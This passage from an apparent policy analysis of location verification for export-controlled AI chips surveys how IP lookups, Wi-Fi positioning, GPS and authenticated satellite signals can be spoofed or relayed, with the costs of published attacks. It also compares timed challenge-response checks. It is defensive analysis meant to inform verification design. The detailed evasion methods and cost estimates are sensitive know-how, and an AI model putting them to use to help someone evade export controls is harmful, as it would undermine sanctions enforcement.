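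Unreliable proxy sellers make it easier for a chip's holder to cheat. To make a chip appear to be in Malaysia, the holder needs only an internet address that a location database lists as Malaysian, and the server can be anywhere. The holder can therefore choose any country that VPN companies advertise, including many where the companies have no equipment.

### Location from Wi-Fi and mobile masts

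A phone or laptop can also work out its position from the radio signals around it. Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts an identifying number. The device sends the numbers it detects to a positioning service, which looks them up in a map of access points and estimates where the device is. Google built its map with its Street View cars, and Apple built one from readings that iPhones send back. Positioning from mobile masts works similarly, but fewer masts are in range and the distance estimates are rougher. IAPS notes that attackers have long exploited several of the protocols behind these methods.

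IAPS also cites a demonstration that cost its creator less than $120. The citation directly follows a sentence about VPNs, software-defined radios and other proxy technologies, but the demonstration used none of these. Journal du Lapin's 2013 blog post *Don’t trust geolocation !* describes using less than €100 of ordinary hardware to broadcast the identifying numbers of access points that were somewhere else. Nearby devices picked up these numbers, sent them to the positioning service and got back the wrong location. The internet address did not change. The figure is therefore the cost of deceiving Wi-Fi positioning as it worked in 2013, not of defeating address look-up.

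The attack worked only when the fake networks outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. At the author's country house, with six real networks in range, the location changed within seconds, but in a city centre with more than 25 the results were erratic. Phones with GPS were only partly fooled, and outdoors they quickly switched to the satellite reading. A defender could check for many new access points appearing suddenly, or for a Wi-Fi location that disagrees with another source.

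A data centre is likely to resemble the country house, because its walls and metal racks block many outside signals and the holder decides which access points operate inside. One transmitter could cover every device in a room, so the cost would grow with the number of sites and hardly at all with the number of chips. The holder may not need fake networks. Journal du Lapin describes how an access point that has been moved keeps its old position on the map until a phone with GPS passes by and corrects it. If a smuggler shipped the Wi-Fi equipment with the servers, both might still appear to be in Singapore.

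### What gambling, streaming and payment companies do

Other industries have used these checks for years against customers who want to cheat. Abdou (2015), in *Internet Location Verification*, explains that gambling law differs between jurisdictions, video services hold licences for particular countries, and card companies treat a purchase from an unexpected place as a sign of fraud. The US Treasury's sanctions office recommends that companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in embargoed countries, and GeoComply says American authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over five years for failing to keep such people out.

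Companies first compare each address with lists of known VPN and proxy servers. These lists go out of date as services change addresses, and ordinary address databases may not register a VPN or proxy at all, according to Spur's *Geolocation Verification*. Companies therefore also compare several signals. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) explains that a browser reveals its preferred language and time zone. A visitor with a Canadian address and a computer set to Moscow time may be using a proxy. ShieldLabs describes the typical spoofer as someone who changes one signal and assumes nobody will check the others.

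Comparing location signals works best when the person faking the location controls only some of them. A gambler may forget to change the time zone, but someone running a server can set its clock, language, network and radio surroundings so that they all agree. Ten matching signals controlled by one person are then little better evidence than one. A useful second signal has to come from a source that person can't control, which is why landmarks that time the device's replies are attractive.

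Most claims that proxy detection works come from companies that sell it. GeoComply says its technology runs on more than 200 million devices, but its paper gives no rate of missed proxies. For AI chips, the company itself recommends timing from trusted servers. Gambling and payment companies can also tolerate some failures that export officials cannot. A bookmaker loses little by missing one customer in a hundred, but a single missed customer in the chip trade may hold thousands of processors.

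### What a match is worth

An address check is still worth having because it costs almost nothing and some chip holders will forget to hide their address. A customer could declare its addresses when it installs the chips, and the verifier could then ask about any change without relying on a public database. But IAPS expects such simple checks to catch only especially careless actors.

A hypothetical example shows why a match proves so little. Suppose customers hold 1,000 chips, 50 of them are in a forbidden country, and 45 of those 50 use a relay. Suppose also that the database places 1 per cent of the other 950 in the wrong country. About 15 chips then fail the check, and five of them are diverted, so a failure raises the chance of diversion from 5 per cent to about a third and is well worth an inspector's time. About 985 chips pass, including the 45 with relays, so a pass lowers the chance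 of diversion only from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

The list of chips that fail the check helps inspectors only if the database is accurate. If it misplaced 40 per cent of honest servers, as several databases did in Leung and Gasser's test, 380 honest chips would fail along with the same five diverted ones, and inspectors would have little reason to start with that list.

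## Checks that trust ordinary GPS

A relay changes the internet address from which a device reports, but not its satellite reading, because the device takes that reading itself. A GPS check therefore blocks the cheapest way around an address check. It is also far more precise, with an error of metres, while an address database may be wrong by many kilometres. However, GPS radio signals are easy to imitate. Researchers have demonstrated this since at least 2002, and by 2018 the equipment cost a few hundred dollars. In nearly all of those trials, the attacker had to fool a receiver from outside. The holder of a region-locked device already has the receiver, which makes fooling it much easier.

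### From arrival times to a position

Each GPS satellite carries an accurate clock and broadcasts a signal containing the time and the satellite's position. A receiver on the ground notes when each signal arrives. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, a 2011 paper, set out the arithmetic. For each satellite, the receiver measures an apparent distance

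R = d + c × b

where d is the true distance, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs at least four satellites. If its clock is wrong by one microsecond, every R is wrong by 300 metres. The receiver can remove this error because it is the same for all the satellites.

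The computed position therefore depends on the differences between arrival times. An ordinary receiver does not measure the direction the signals come from. Its antenna picks up one mixed signal, which the receiver separates using each satellite's code. If a single transmitter in Shenzhen sends imitations of several satellites' signals, with the time differences a receiver in Penang would observe, a receiver near the transmitter will compute a position in Penang.

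Anyone can imitate civil GPS signals because they are public, faint and unsigned. The US government publishes their full specification so that manufacturers can build receivers. The data they carry are highly predictable, according to Bhatti and Humphreys in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals arrive very weak and a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Nothing in an ordinary civil signal lets a receiver check who sent it. Military GPS signals use secret codes, and some newer civil signals carry signatures, which the next section covers.

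### Published demonstrations and their prices

The simplest attack uses a signal simulator, a laboratory instrument that produces artificial GPS signals for testing receivers. Tippenhauer and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers carried a simulator in one truck and took over the GPS receiver in another. Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, put the price of a modern simulator at up to $400,000, but found that anyone could rent one for less than $1,000 a week. They thought such attacks would be fairly easy to notice, because a simulator's signals are usually not synchronized with the genuine ones, so the receiver loses track of the satellites for a time or its clock suddenly jumps.

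Humphreys and colleagues wanted to know whether a cheaper device could avoid these signs. They had asked four makers of high-quality receivers about spoofing, and all four knew of the weakness but had done nothing about it. They then built a portable device that receives the genuine signals and generates imitations aligned with them. The imitations grow stronger until the receiver follows them, then slowly lead it to a false position.

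The hardware cost about $1,500. Three experienced developers spent about 40 hours each on the new software, but they started from a software receiver that had already taken hundreds of hours to write. They did not test the device over the air, because American rules forbid transmitting in the GPS band. Instead they mixed imitation GPS signals with a recording of genuine ones and fed the result to a target receiver, which followed the false signal within about 30 seconds.

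Tippenhauer and colleagues measured how precise an attacker's signals have to be. They simulated both the genuine and the false signals, sent them through cables to a commercial receiver, and varied one kind of error at a time. Inaccurate signals often failed or made the reported position jump. In one run, the receiver accepted the false position for a while and then went back to the true one. An attacker who has to take over a working receiver without a visible jump therefore needs good equipment and a good estimate of the receiver's location.

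In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys spoofed a drone's GPS in a demonstration for the US Department of Homeland Security. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Megayacht News (2013). Whatley (2013) reported in *UT researchers hack yacht’s GPS system* that the drone was hovering when the false signals made its autopilot dive towards the ground.

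The best-known trial was a year later on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, whose captain had heard Humphreys speak and invited the team aboard. According to the university's Cockrell School of Engineering, two students aimed a briefcase-sized box from the upper deck at the ship's two GPS antennas. Bhatti and Humphreys describe making the ship appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as it might in an ocean current. When the captain steered to correct the drift, the yacht moved off its planned course, but his instruments showed it returning to that course and no alarm sounded.

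Bhatti and Humphreys had also written a detector that compared the GPS position with the ship's heading and speed. When they ran it on the recorded data afterwards, it missed the slow drift. In a later stage of the trial, the false drift was four times as fast, and the detector caught it in four of the five test schedules they tried. They calculated that, in the worst attacks they considered, the ship had a nearly 90 per cent chance of leaving a 200-metre safety corridor before the detector reacted.

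Press accounts differ on the device's price. MIT Technology Review's *“Spoofers” Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013) gives about $2,000, and Nextgov's *University of Texas Team Hijacks $80 Million Yacht* (2013) gives $3,000. Neither figure includes labour. Daniel Shepard, one of the students, told Whatley that five doctoral students had needed about five years to develop the device to that point.

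*All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on car navigation. The researchers built a small spoofer from $223 of components and tested it at night in an empty car park in Chengdu, with a permit from the local radio authority. It took control of the GPS on a phone in another car in about a minute or less. It worked every time at up to 40 metres, failed in a fifth of attempts at 50 metres and always failed at 60. The researchers also wrote software that chose false positions so that the navigation instructions matched the real roads. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 volunteers followed the false directions to every wrong destination.

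This is the demonstration whose cost IAPS rounds to $200, a figure that covers only the components.

| Year | Target | Result | Equipment | Not in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A receiver in the laboratory (Humphreys and colleagues) | Followed false signals mixed with a recording | About $1,500 | Transmission, 120 hours of new work, the existing software |
| 2012 | A hovering drone (Megayacht News) | Dived towards the ground | About $1,000 | Development |
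| 2013 | A yacht at sea (Bhatti and Humphreys) | Left its course with no alarm | $2,000 or $3,000 | About 25 person-years of development |
| 2018 | Phones used for car navigation (Zeng and colleagues) | Accepted false positions at up to 40–50 metres | $223 | The researchers' time |

These prices are for attacks of different quality, which explains part of the apparent fall between 2013 and 2018. The yacht device took over its target smoothly, while Zeng and colleagues chose low-cost methods and noted that a smooth takeover needs specialised, expensive hardware.

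The labour cost fell much more. Assuming a doctoral student costs $50,000 a year, the 25 person-years behind the yacht trial cost $1.25 million, several hundred times the price of the equipment. Zeng and colleagues avoided most of this expense by generating the signals with open-source software. Humphreys recalls an early warning of this from the GNSS researcher Logan Scott, who accepted that building a spoofer was hard but argued that people with little skill could easily download one and run it on commercial hardware.

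In 2013 Shepard told Whatley that spoofing was beyond ordinary people and most terrorist groups, but that a state agency could do it. Five years later the equipment cost less than many phones. AI chips may stay in use for several years, so a specification should allow for a similar fall in the cost of an attack in that time.

### When the attacker holds the receiver

The Texas team had to work near a ship's antennas without disturbing the crew's instruments. Zeng and colleagues had to stay within about 50 metres of a moving car without the driver noticing anything odd. Both groups had to overpower genuine signals that the receiver was already using. These constraints account for most of the difficulty, and few of them apply to a company that wants its own chips to report a false position. The company can leave a transmitter next to the chips. It can also shield the room or replace the antenna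 with a cable, so that no genuine signal competes.

The spoofing literature mentions this case in passing. Humphreys and colleagues list a simulator's size and visibility as drawbacks for an attacker, but note that neither matters if the receiver's custodian is complicit, as when a fishing skipper spoofs the monitoring unit on his own boat so that he can fish in forbidden waters. Tippenhauer and colleagues likewise treat spoofing as trivial for an attacker who fully controls what reaches each antenna, since he can supply the signals for any location.

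Laboratory tests come closest to the holder's situation, so they apply to region locks more directly than the sea trial does. The Texas laboratory reported in GPS World that no civil receiver it had tested had withstood an attack by an improved version of the 2008 device. The researchers always ran these tests through a cable or inside a radio enclosure. An outside attacker, such as one targeting a ship, would not have that access to the receiver, but a data-centre operator can arrange the same conditions in an afternoon.

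The holder of a smuggled chip also doesn't have to move its false position gradually. The drift in the yacht trial escaped detection because it moved at half a metre per second. At that speed, a false position would take almost two months to cover the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur. But if the chip first starts up among false signals, its first reading is already in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier has no earlier reading that contradicts it.

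Protecting the receiver or its messages does not help either. Tippenhauer and colleagues discuss a cargo truck whose GPS unit sat in a tamper-proof case and sent cryptographically authenticated reports to a monitoring centre. A thief who transmitted false signals near the truck could still make the unit report a false route with a valid signature, as could happen with an attested chip.

The holder's advantage shrinks if only part of the organisation is cheating. Inside GNSS's *The GPS Dot and its Discontents* lists a moonlighting employee in the company car among the likely users of spoofers and jammers. A technician hiding a few stolen servers from an honest employer would have to conceal his transmitter from colleagues, and other machines in the same room might start reporting false positions too. But if management is running the scheme, one or two trusted people can install and maintain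 the equipment, which leaves much less to discover than the staged inspections alleged in the Super Micro case.

### What happens to the usual alarms

Engineers have proposed ways to detect GPS spoofing for more than twenty years. Humphreys and colleagues cite a memorandum from the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, that recommended checking signal strength, arrival times, motion sensors, polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves), direction of arrival and cryptographic signatures. Most of these checks detect side effects of an outside attack, and the device's holder can often avoid producing those side effects.

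| Check | Sign of spoofing | Value when the holder is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength and timing | A sudden rise in power, a lost signal or a clock jump during the takeover | Low, because the device can start up among the false signals |
| Motion sensors | GPS shows movement that the sensors do not, or the reverse | Low, because a chip in a rack stays still and so does its false position |
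| Direction of arrival | All the signals come from one direction | Some, unless the holder supplies each antenna separately |
| Comparison between receivers | Devices in different places report the same position | Some, if the verifier knows how far apart the devices are |
| People and other instruments | A navigator sees that the position contradicts the surroundings | Low, because the people on site work for the holder |

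For the timing check, Humphreys and colleagues suggested treating a clock jump of more than 100 nanoseconds as possible spoofing. This makes sense on a ship in open water, which normally has an unbroken view of the sky. A receiver inside a building may lose and regain the satellites many times a day, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off each time. Crude attacks that a ship's receiver could notice may therefore pass indoors, in which case the holder does not need the costly smooth takeover.

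Checking the direction signals arrive from is harder to defeat. Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, and a receiver with two or more antennas can tell when all its signals come from a single transmitter instead. Humphreys and colleagues considered this the only check within the receiver that would fully stop a single-transmitter version of their spoofer. They also wrote that it could be defeated by using one synchronised spoofer for each antenna, and concluded that only cryptographic authentication would stop that. Bhatti and Humphreys thought the size and cost of the extra antennas tolerable for ships, but IAPS doubts that AI chips have room for them.

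Comparing receivers exploits a limit that Tippenhauer and colleagues proved. One transmitter can make any number of receivers report a false location, but they all report the same one, because every receiver in range observes the same time differences between the fake satellite signals. Their clocks differ by about 100 nanoseconds for every 30 metres of difference in their distance from the transmitter. To preserve the true spacing of five or more receivers, the attacker has to transmit each satellite's fake signal from a different place, and only one place will work for each. A verifier could therefore require position reports from devices in several buildings at known distances from each other and check whether the reported distances match.

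The check is much less useful within one room. Two racks 20 metres apart should report positions 20 metres apart, but the normal error of civil GPS can exceed that and hide the difference. A holder could also avoid the limit by giving each receiver its own signal. Tippenhauer and colleagues note that the number of transmitting antennas then grows with the number of receivers, which at least makes part of the cost rise with each device.

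Receivers that use several frequencies and several satellite systems are harder to spoof. Humphreys (2010), in *Spoofing Civil GPS-Based Timing*, told a US government advisory board that such receivers resist spoofing inherently, but that the vast majority of receivers in critical applications used a single frequency. Bhatti told Whatley in 2013, when Europe's Galileo was still incomplete, that he expected attackers would eventually have to imitate every system at once, at greater expense. A region lock gains this protection only if it rejects a position based on GPS alone. Otherwise the holder can block the other systems and imitate only GPS. Because the extra equipment would still serve a whole room, it would raise the cost per site much more than the cost per chip.

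### A room of 1,000 chips

The prices above allow a rough estimate of how much a GPS check adds to a smuggler's costs. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is at most $37,500 per chip, a reasonable figure for what buyers in a restricted country have paid, though not a current list price.

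Suppose a company has diverted 1,000 chips, worth up to $37.5 million, to one room, and each chip runs only if its own GPS receiver reports a permitted country. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the chips fill about 32 racks. One transmitter with the 40-metre range that Zeng and colleagues measured outdoors could cover the room, though metal racks might block some of the signal. The table shows the cost under increasingly pessimistic assumptions.

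| Assumption | Total cost | Cost per chip | Share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of equipment at $223 | $223 | $0.22 | 0.0006% |
| Ten sets, because the racks block signals | $2,230 | $2.23 | 0.006% |
| One set, plus a specialist for a year at $200,000 | $200,223 | $200 | 0.5% |
| A separate set for every chip | $223,000 | $223 | 0.6% |

The specialist's pay is an assumption, and the other figures follow from the published price. In the first three rows the attacker pays once per site, so the cost per chip would be about a tenth as much in a room of 10,000 chips, provided the same equipment covered the larger room. In the last row, the check is designed so that the attacker must buy equipment for each device. This makes the total a thousand times higher, but it is still less than one per cent of the price of the chips.

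Small smugglers can also afford the attack. A smuggler with ten chips would pay $22.30 per chip for the GPS equipment, but up to $140,000 per chip for a year's rent of the private fibre line that could deceive a timed check. Even someone with a single smuggled chip can buy the GPS equipment for well under one per cent of the chip's value, so a GPS check lacks the main advantage that a timed check has against small smugglers.

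In the deterrence condition G < C + pL, C is then so close to zero that any deterrence must come from pL, the chance of being caught times the resulting loss. The GPS reading itself adds little to that chance, because a false reading looks like a true one. Transmitting false GPS signals could attract attention if they leak out and disturb phones or other equipment nearby. Zeng and colleagues measured signal strength at the edge of their car park to make sure this did not happen. But little signal leaks if the holder uses a cable or a room with thick metal walls.

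### Poor reception inside data centres

An honest operator may be unable to get a GPS reading at all. IAPS and AI Frontiers both expect poor reception inside data centres, but neither gives measurements, and reception probably varies widely between a steel-clad hall and a server room with windows. Anyone who plans to require GPS readings should first measure reception in typical buildings.

Operators could run a cable from a rooftop antenna to the machines, but this makes cheating easier because the verifier would depend on a cable that the holder installed and can unplug. A single false source connected in place of the antenna would reach every device on the cable. A specification might require a sealed antenna and regular inspections, which would restore some confidence, but inspectors visiting the site could count the chips instead.

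Without such an antenna, a rule that treats a missing GPS position as suspicious would flag mainly honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers hold 1,000 chips, that 50 of these have been diverted to a forbidden country, and that 60 per cent of the other 950 have no GPS reception. If the smugglers feed false signals to all 50 diverted chips, 570 chips report no position, none of them diverted, and 430 report a permitted position, 50 of them diverted. A chip that reports a permitted position is then more than twice as likely to be diverted as a chip picked at random (about 12 per cent compared with 5).

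The example assumes that every smuggler spoofs GPS, but some will not. A chip that reports its true position in a forbidden country is useful evidence, and GPS would also expose a shipment that went to the wrong place by mistake. IAPS accepts that GPS might be enough for minimally adversarial holders, but those holders will not improve a weak signal, so a GPS check suits them only where reception is already good. Reception may be good for machine tools in a workshop with a rooftop antenna, or for vehicles and equipment that work outdoors, but it is unlikely to be good for most racks of AI chips.

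## Satellite signals that can prove their origin

Ordinary GPS signals are cheap to forge because they carry no proof of who sent them. Several satellite systems now add such proof, or plan to, and its value depends on which part of the signal it covers. A system can authenticate the navigation data, which give the satellite's orbit and the time, the ranging code, which is the fast pattern whose arrival the receiver times, or both. In 2026 civilian users can authenticate only the data, and Europe's Galileo was the first system to offer this worldwide.

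### Releasing the key late

Galileo's service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It has very little room to put a digital signature on every message. According to *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026), a satellite has 600 bits for the whole service every 30 seconds, and one signature of the kind Galileo uses takes 512 of them.

A tag, a short code computed from the data with a secret key, needs only 40 bits. Normally, though, a receiver must hold the same secret key to check a tag, so anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge signals for all the others. Galileo avoids this by publishing each key shortly after using it:

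1. Galileo's operators generate a long chain of keys in advance. Each key is the result of applying a one-way function to the key after it. Anyone who has a later key can compute the earlier ones, but nobody can work forwards. The operators sign the first key with an ordinary digital signature.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data during one 30-second period.
3. In the next period it broadcasts a tag, computed from those data with a key that nobody outside the system has yet seen.
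4. In the third period it broadcasts the key.
5. The receiver applies the one-way function to the new key and checks that the result leads back to a key it already trusts. It then computes the tag itself from the stored data. If the two tags match, the data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them.

A forger who guesses a 40-bit tag has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right. But once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags, as *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) explains. The receiver therefore needs a clock to check that each tag arrived before its key was released. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require a clock accurate to within 15 seconds, or within 165 seconds for tags whose keys are released five minutes later. A receiver that meets neither limit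 must not use OSNMA.

This requirement matters more when the device's holder may be the forger. If he could set the clock back, he could pass off signals made with published keys as fresh ones. A battery-powered quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so it exceeds the 15-second limit after nine days and the 165-second limit after about three months. A chip that spends longer than that in a warehouse needs the time from a secure server before it can safely accept satellite signals again. The holder can delay the server's answer, but an answer that arrives within a second of the request is at most a second out of date.

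Simon points out that an OSNMA receiver stores no secret keys for a thief to extract. However, a holder who replaced the stored public key with his own could sign any signal he liked, and the receiver would accept it. The device must protect the public key from replacement, much as it protects the private key that proves its identity.

### OSNMA in 2026

The European Commission declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*, it is free, it covers almost the whole world, and many receivers need only new software to use it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports growing use in professional receivers and a Qualinx chip that brings the service to wearables and asset trackers.

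Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a smart tachograph with OSNMA. Tachographs record driving times, which drivers and hauliers sometimes have reason to falsify, so the requirement is the nearest large-scale parallel to a region lock. An EU-funded project that built OSNMA into tachographs combined it with other anti-spoofing techniques.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rates the protection as sufficient for consumer and professional use but below governmental standards. It does not guarantee that a position computed with OSNMA is authentic, because that depends on the receiver. The EU currently has no plans to certify receivers, so a regulator that wants to rely on OSNMA would have to write and run its own test.

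A region lock that uses OSNMA must still reject positions based on unsigned GPS. Galileo plans to broadcast authentication tags for GPS data too, but not until after 2027 (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*).

### Genuine signals from somewhere else

OSNMA shows that the data came from Galileo, but a receiver computes its position from arrival times, which the tags do not cover. According to the EU's receiver guidelines, the resulting position "cannot be considered authenticated". A holder could combine genuine data with false ranging signals. He could also replay genuine signals by relaying them from an antenna in Penang to a chip in Shenzhen. The chip would compute the antenna's position, and every tag would be valid. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) cites several studies of replay attacks on OSNMA.

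A replayed signal always arrives late, because it has to travel from the antenna to the device. A receiver with a cheap clock puts the delay down to its own clock error, but one with an accurate independent clock can notice it. Suppose that the clock may be wrong by up to e milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the greatest distance in kilometres between the device and the antenna that a plain relay can hide is

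D = 300 × e

| Possible clock error | Distance a relay can hide |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds (the OSNMA limit) | 4.5 million km |
| 20 milliseconds | 6,000 km |
| 1 millisecond | 300 km |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 30 km |

The clock that OSNMA requires is therefore useless against a relay. Network time is not accurate enough either. The guidelines expect it to be accurate to tens of milliseconds over the public internet, but light covers the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about 8 milliseconds.

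Getting more accurate time over the network requires a server so close that the exchange already roughly locates the device. The holder can delay messages in one direction and not the other, so the device can be certain of the time to within a millisecond only if the server's reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request. By the fibre formula for landmarks, a reply that fast places the device within 200 kilometres of the server. The satellites then only refine that location.

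An independent satellite check needs a clock that is set before the holder receives the device and then keeps time unaided. The quartz clock assumed above drifts by a millisecond in 50 seconds. Staying within a millisecond for a month requires a clock accurate to about four parts in ten billion, which means an atomic clock.

### Codes on the ranging signal itself

Authenticating the ranging code stops the holder from making up arrival times for a place of his choice, which is his easier option. Galileo is preparing a Signal Authentication Service (SAS) to do this. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, the satellites encrypt the ranging code on one of their signals. A server publishes short pieces of that code in advance, each encrypted with an OSNMA key that Galileo releases later. The receiver records the signal, waits for the key,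 decrypts the piece of code and looks for it in the recording. Its position there gives the arrival time. As with OSNMA, the receiver holds no secret.

GPS has a similar plan called Chimera, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication. The satellites would insert unpredictable marks into the public ranging code, and the operators would later release the key that shows where the marks belong. According to The Cipher Brief, the US Air Force Research Laboratory designed Chimera to authenticate the orbit data and the range together. *Four Pillars of Modernization* (Scott, 2025) puts the authentication time at about six seconds when the keys arrive over a fast separate channel.

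The holder can still get around these codes by relaying a real signal, because the relay passes on the marks and the encrypted code along with everything else. He now needs an antenna at the place he claims to be, and a link from there to the chips. This adds the cost of rent and a line for each site but almost nothing for each chip, since one relayed signal can serve a whole room. The chips would all report the position of a single antenna, but so would the chips in a legitimate data centre with one antenna on its roof.

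How hard it is for an attacker to use a relay depends on the claim being checked. To pass a check of "not in China", he can rent a roof anywhere outside China. To pass "at this address", he needs an antenna at the registered site, where an inspector may find it. An accurate clock can also help detect a relay, so a specification that requires authenticated ranging should require the clock as well.

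### Who may use these signals

| Service | What it authenticates | Access and status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | Data | Free to all; operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo SAS | Ranging code | Public; in testing, with initial service planned after 2027 |
| GPS Chimera | Data and ranging code | Meant for civil users; experimental |
| Galileo Public Regulated Service | Data and ranging code, in real time | Authorised government users only |
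| GPS M-code | Encrypted military signal | Reserved for the military |
| Satellite Time and Location (STL) | Separate signal from low orbit | Commercial, so someone must pay for access |

Chimera is further from deployment than its age suggests. NTS-3, the experimental satellite meant to test it, launched on 12 August 2025. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026), an August 2026 draft marked experimental, was still only a proposal for how to format Chimera's keys for distribution. According to the U.S. Space Force (2026), the only fully operational civil GPS signal in April 2026 was the old unsigned one.

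The encrypted government signals offer the strongest protection, but they are a poor fit for a region lock because their receivers have to hold secrets. An exporting government would be putting those secrets in commercial hardware held by the people it suspects, and if someone extracted them, its armed forces could suffer far more harm than a few smuggled chips would cause. IAPS adds that even encrypted signals might be open to replay, depending on how the system works.

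STL comes from satellites about 780 kilometres up, whereas GPS satellites orbit at 20,200 kilometres. With the same transmitter and antenna, a signal from overhead would arrive about 670 times stronger, so low orbit could make indoor reception easier. O'Gara and colleagues think STL and OSNMA may resist spoofing better than GPS. They expect the operators of a location check to pay for access to the relevant satellite services, and want a secure clock near the chip to guard against replay. A low orbit does not prevent relaying, because the holder can still pass on any signal his antenna receives in Penang.

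### Receivers that look for signs of spoofing

Some receivers try to recognise a false signal without any codes. When an outside attacker takes over a receiver, the genuine signal is usually still present, and the EU's guidelines suggest searching for traces of it around the signal the receiver is following. Ranganathan and co-authors built a spoofing-resistant receiver based on this idea in 2016. The guidelines also suggest comparing the receiver's amplification with the signal's strength to detect unusual power.

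Neither test helps much against a holder, who can shield out the genuine signal and choose the power of his own.

OSNMA's tags are unpredictable, so a forger who rebuilds a signal must receive each bit before repeating it, and a careful receiver can also check for the resulting delay. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, claims on its page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that this makes the signals difficult to replay. The claim holds only for receivers that check for the delay, and even they would accept a relay of the whole unchanged signal unless they also had an accurate clock.

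Multiple antennas and a motion sensor protect better against location faking in a sealed unit on the roof than on the chip. To feed each antenna its own signal, the holder would have to break the seal or transmit from several directions at once. The motion sensor can detect if someone takes the unit off the roof. The EU's guidelines also recommend measures against tampering with the receiver and its antenna.

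### On the chip or on the roof

The two main assessments of these options for AI chips reach different conclusions, partly because they put the receiver in different places. In 2024, IAPS called spoofing-resistant receivers and encrypted signals promising but "probably not feasible" for the moment, because the chip lacked room for extra parts and the encrypted signals were either undeveloped or military. IAPS thought heavy investment might make these options good enough even against covert and open adversaries, but could not say who would pay.

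O'Gara and colleagues (2025) assume that owners or users install antennas for their chips. In that case, they write, satellite signals could supplement or even replace timed checks over the internet if the signals prove secure and affordable. They see the most value where accuracy matters most, such as at sites near the border of a country under export controls.

OSNMA has launched since then, which partly answers the objection that such signals were undeveloped. It does not stop relays, which a smuggler near a border would use. To detect a relay across the 100 kilometres between Gdańsk and Kaliningrad, the clock must be accurate to within a third of a millisecond. That would be hard to achieve in every chip but is plausible for one sealed unit per building, with its own antennas, atomic clock and signing key.

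Such a unit proves only its own location. The holder could leave it on a roof in Gdańsk and run the chips in Kaliningrad, so each chip must also show that it is close to the unit. A timed exchange between the two can show this, because 100 kilometres of fibre adds at least a millisecond to the round trip, far more than the cabling inside a building. The unit then serves as a landmark whose position the satellite signals confirm.

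The unit costs less per chip at larger sites. At a hypothetical price of $20,000, an operator with 1,000 chips would pay $20 per chip, while one with ten would pay $2,000 per chip. A small site would probably spend less by posting a few chips to an embassy.

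## Checks that time the device's answer

A chip in Shenzhen can use an internet address in Penang or receive satellite signals relayed from a roof there, but neither lets it answer a timed challenge sooner. The landmark's challenge still has to reach Shenzhen and the signed answer still has to come back, so a relay can only lengthen the trip. This holds only if the signing key stays in the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it.

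### From a reply time to a distance

Let R be the round-trip time in milliseconds. The shorter of the two trips took at most R/2, so the fibre limit D = 200 × T and the matching limit for light in a vacuum become

D = 100 × R (fibre)

D = 150 × R (vacuum)

The vacuum formula stays valid no matter what equipment the device's holder buys, but the fibre formula can fail if part of the path runs through air or space, where signals travel faster than in glass.

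R includes the time the device takes to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of at least 200 kilometres even for a chip in the same building as the landmark. If the verifier subtracts a typical signing time, a device that signs a millisecond faster could be 100 kilometres further away than the formula allows, so it is safer to subtract only a time that the hardware can't beat, or nothing. Designers can also keep signing out of the measured time by having the chip send a quick reply first and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The quick reply must depend on a secret that the chip committed to beforehand, or another machine could send it.

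The landmark should do all the timing. In IAPS's simplified account, the device sends a message containing the current time, but the holder could set the device's clock wrong. If the landmark records both when it sends a message and when it receives the reply, the device needs no trusted clock, whereas a satellite check needs a very good one to catch a relay.

The challenge must also be unpredictable. Ordinary "ping" messages, which network engineers use to measure delays, are predictable, so a machine can send its reply before the ping arrives. Abdou showed that an attacker can make these delays look shorter as well as longer. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* reports that an attacker who does both can forge a position to within a few tens of kilometres of the intended one. A fresh random challenge with a signed answer prevents an attacker from making the delay look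 shorter.

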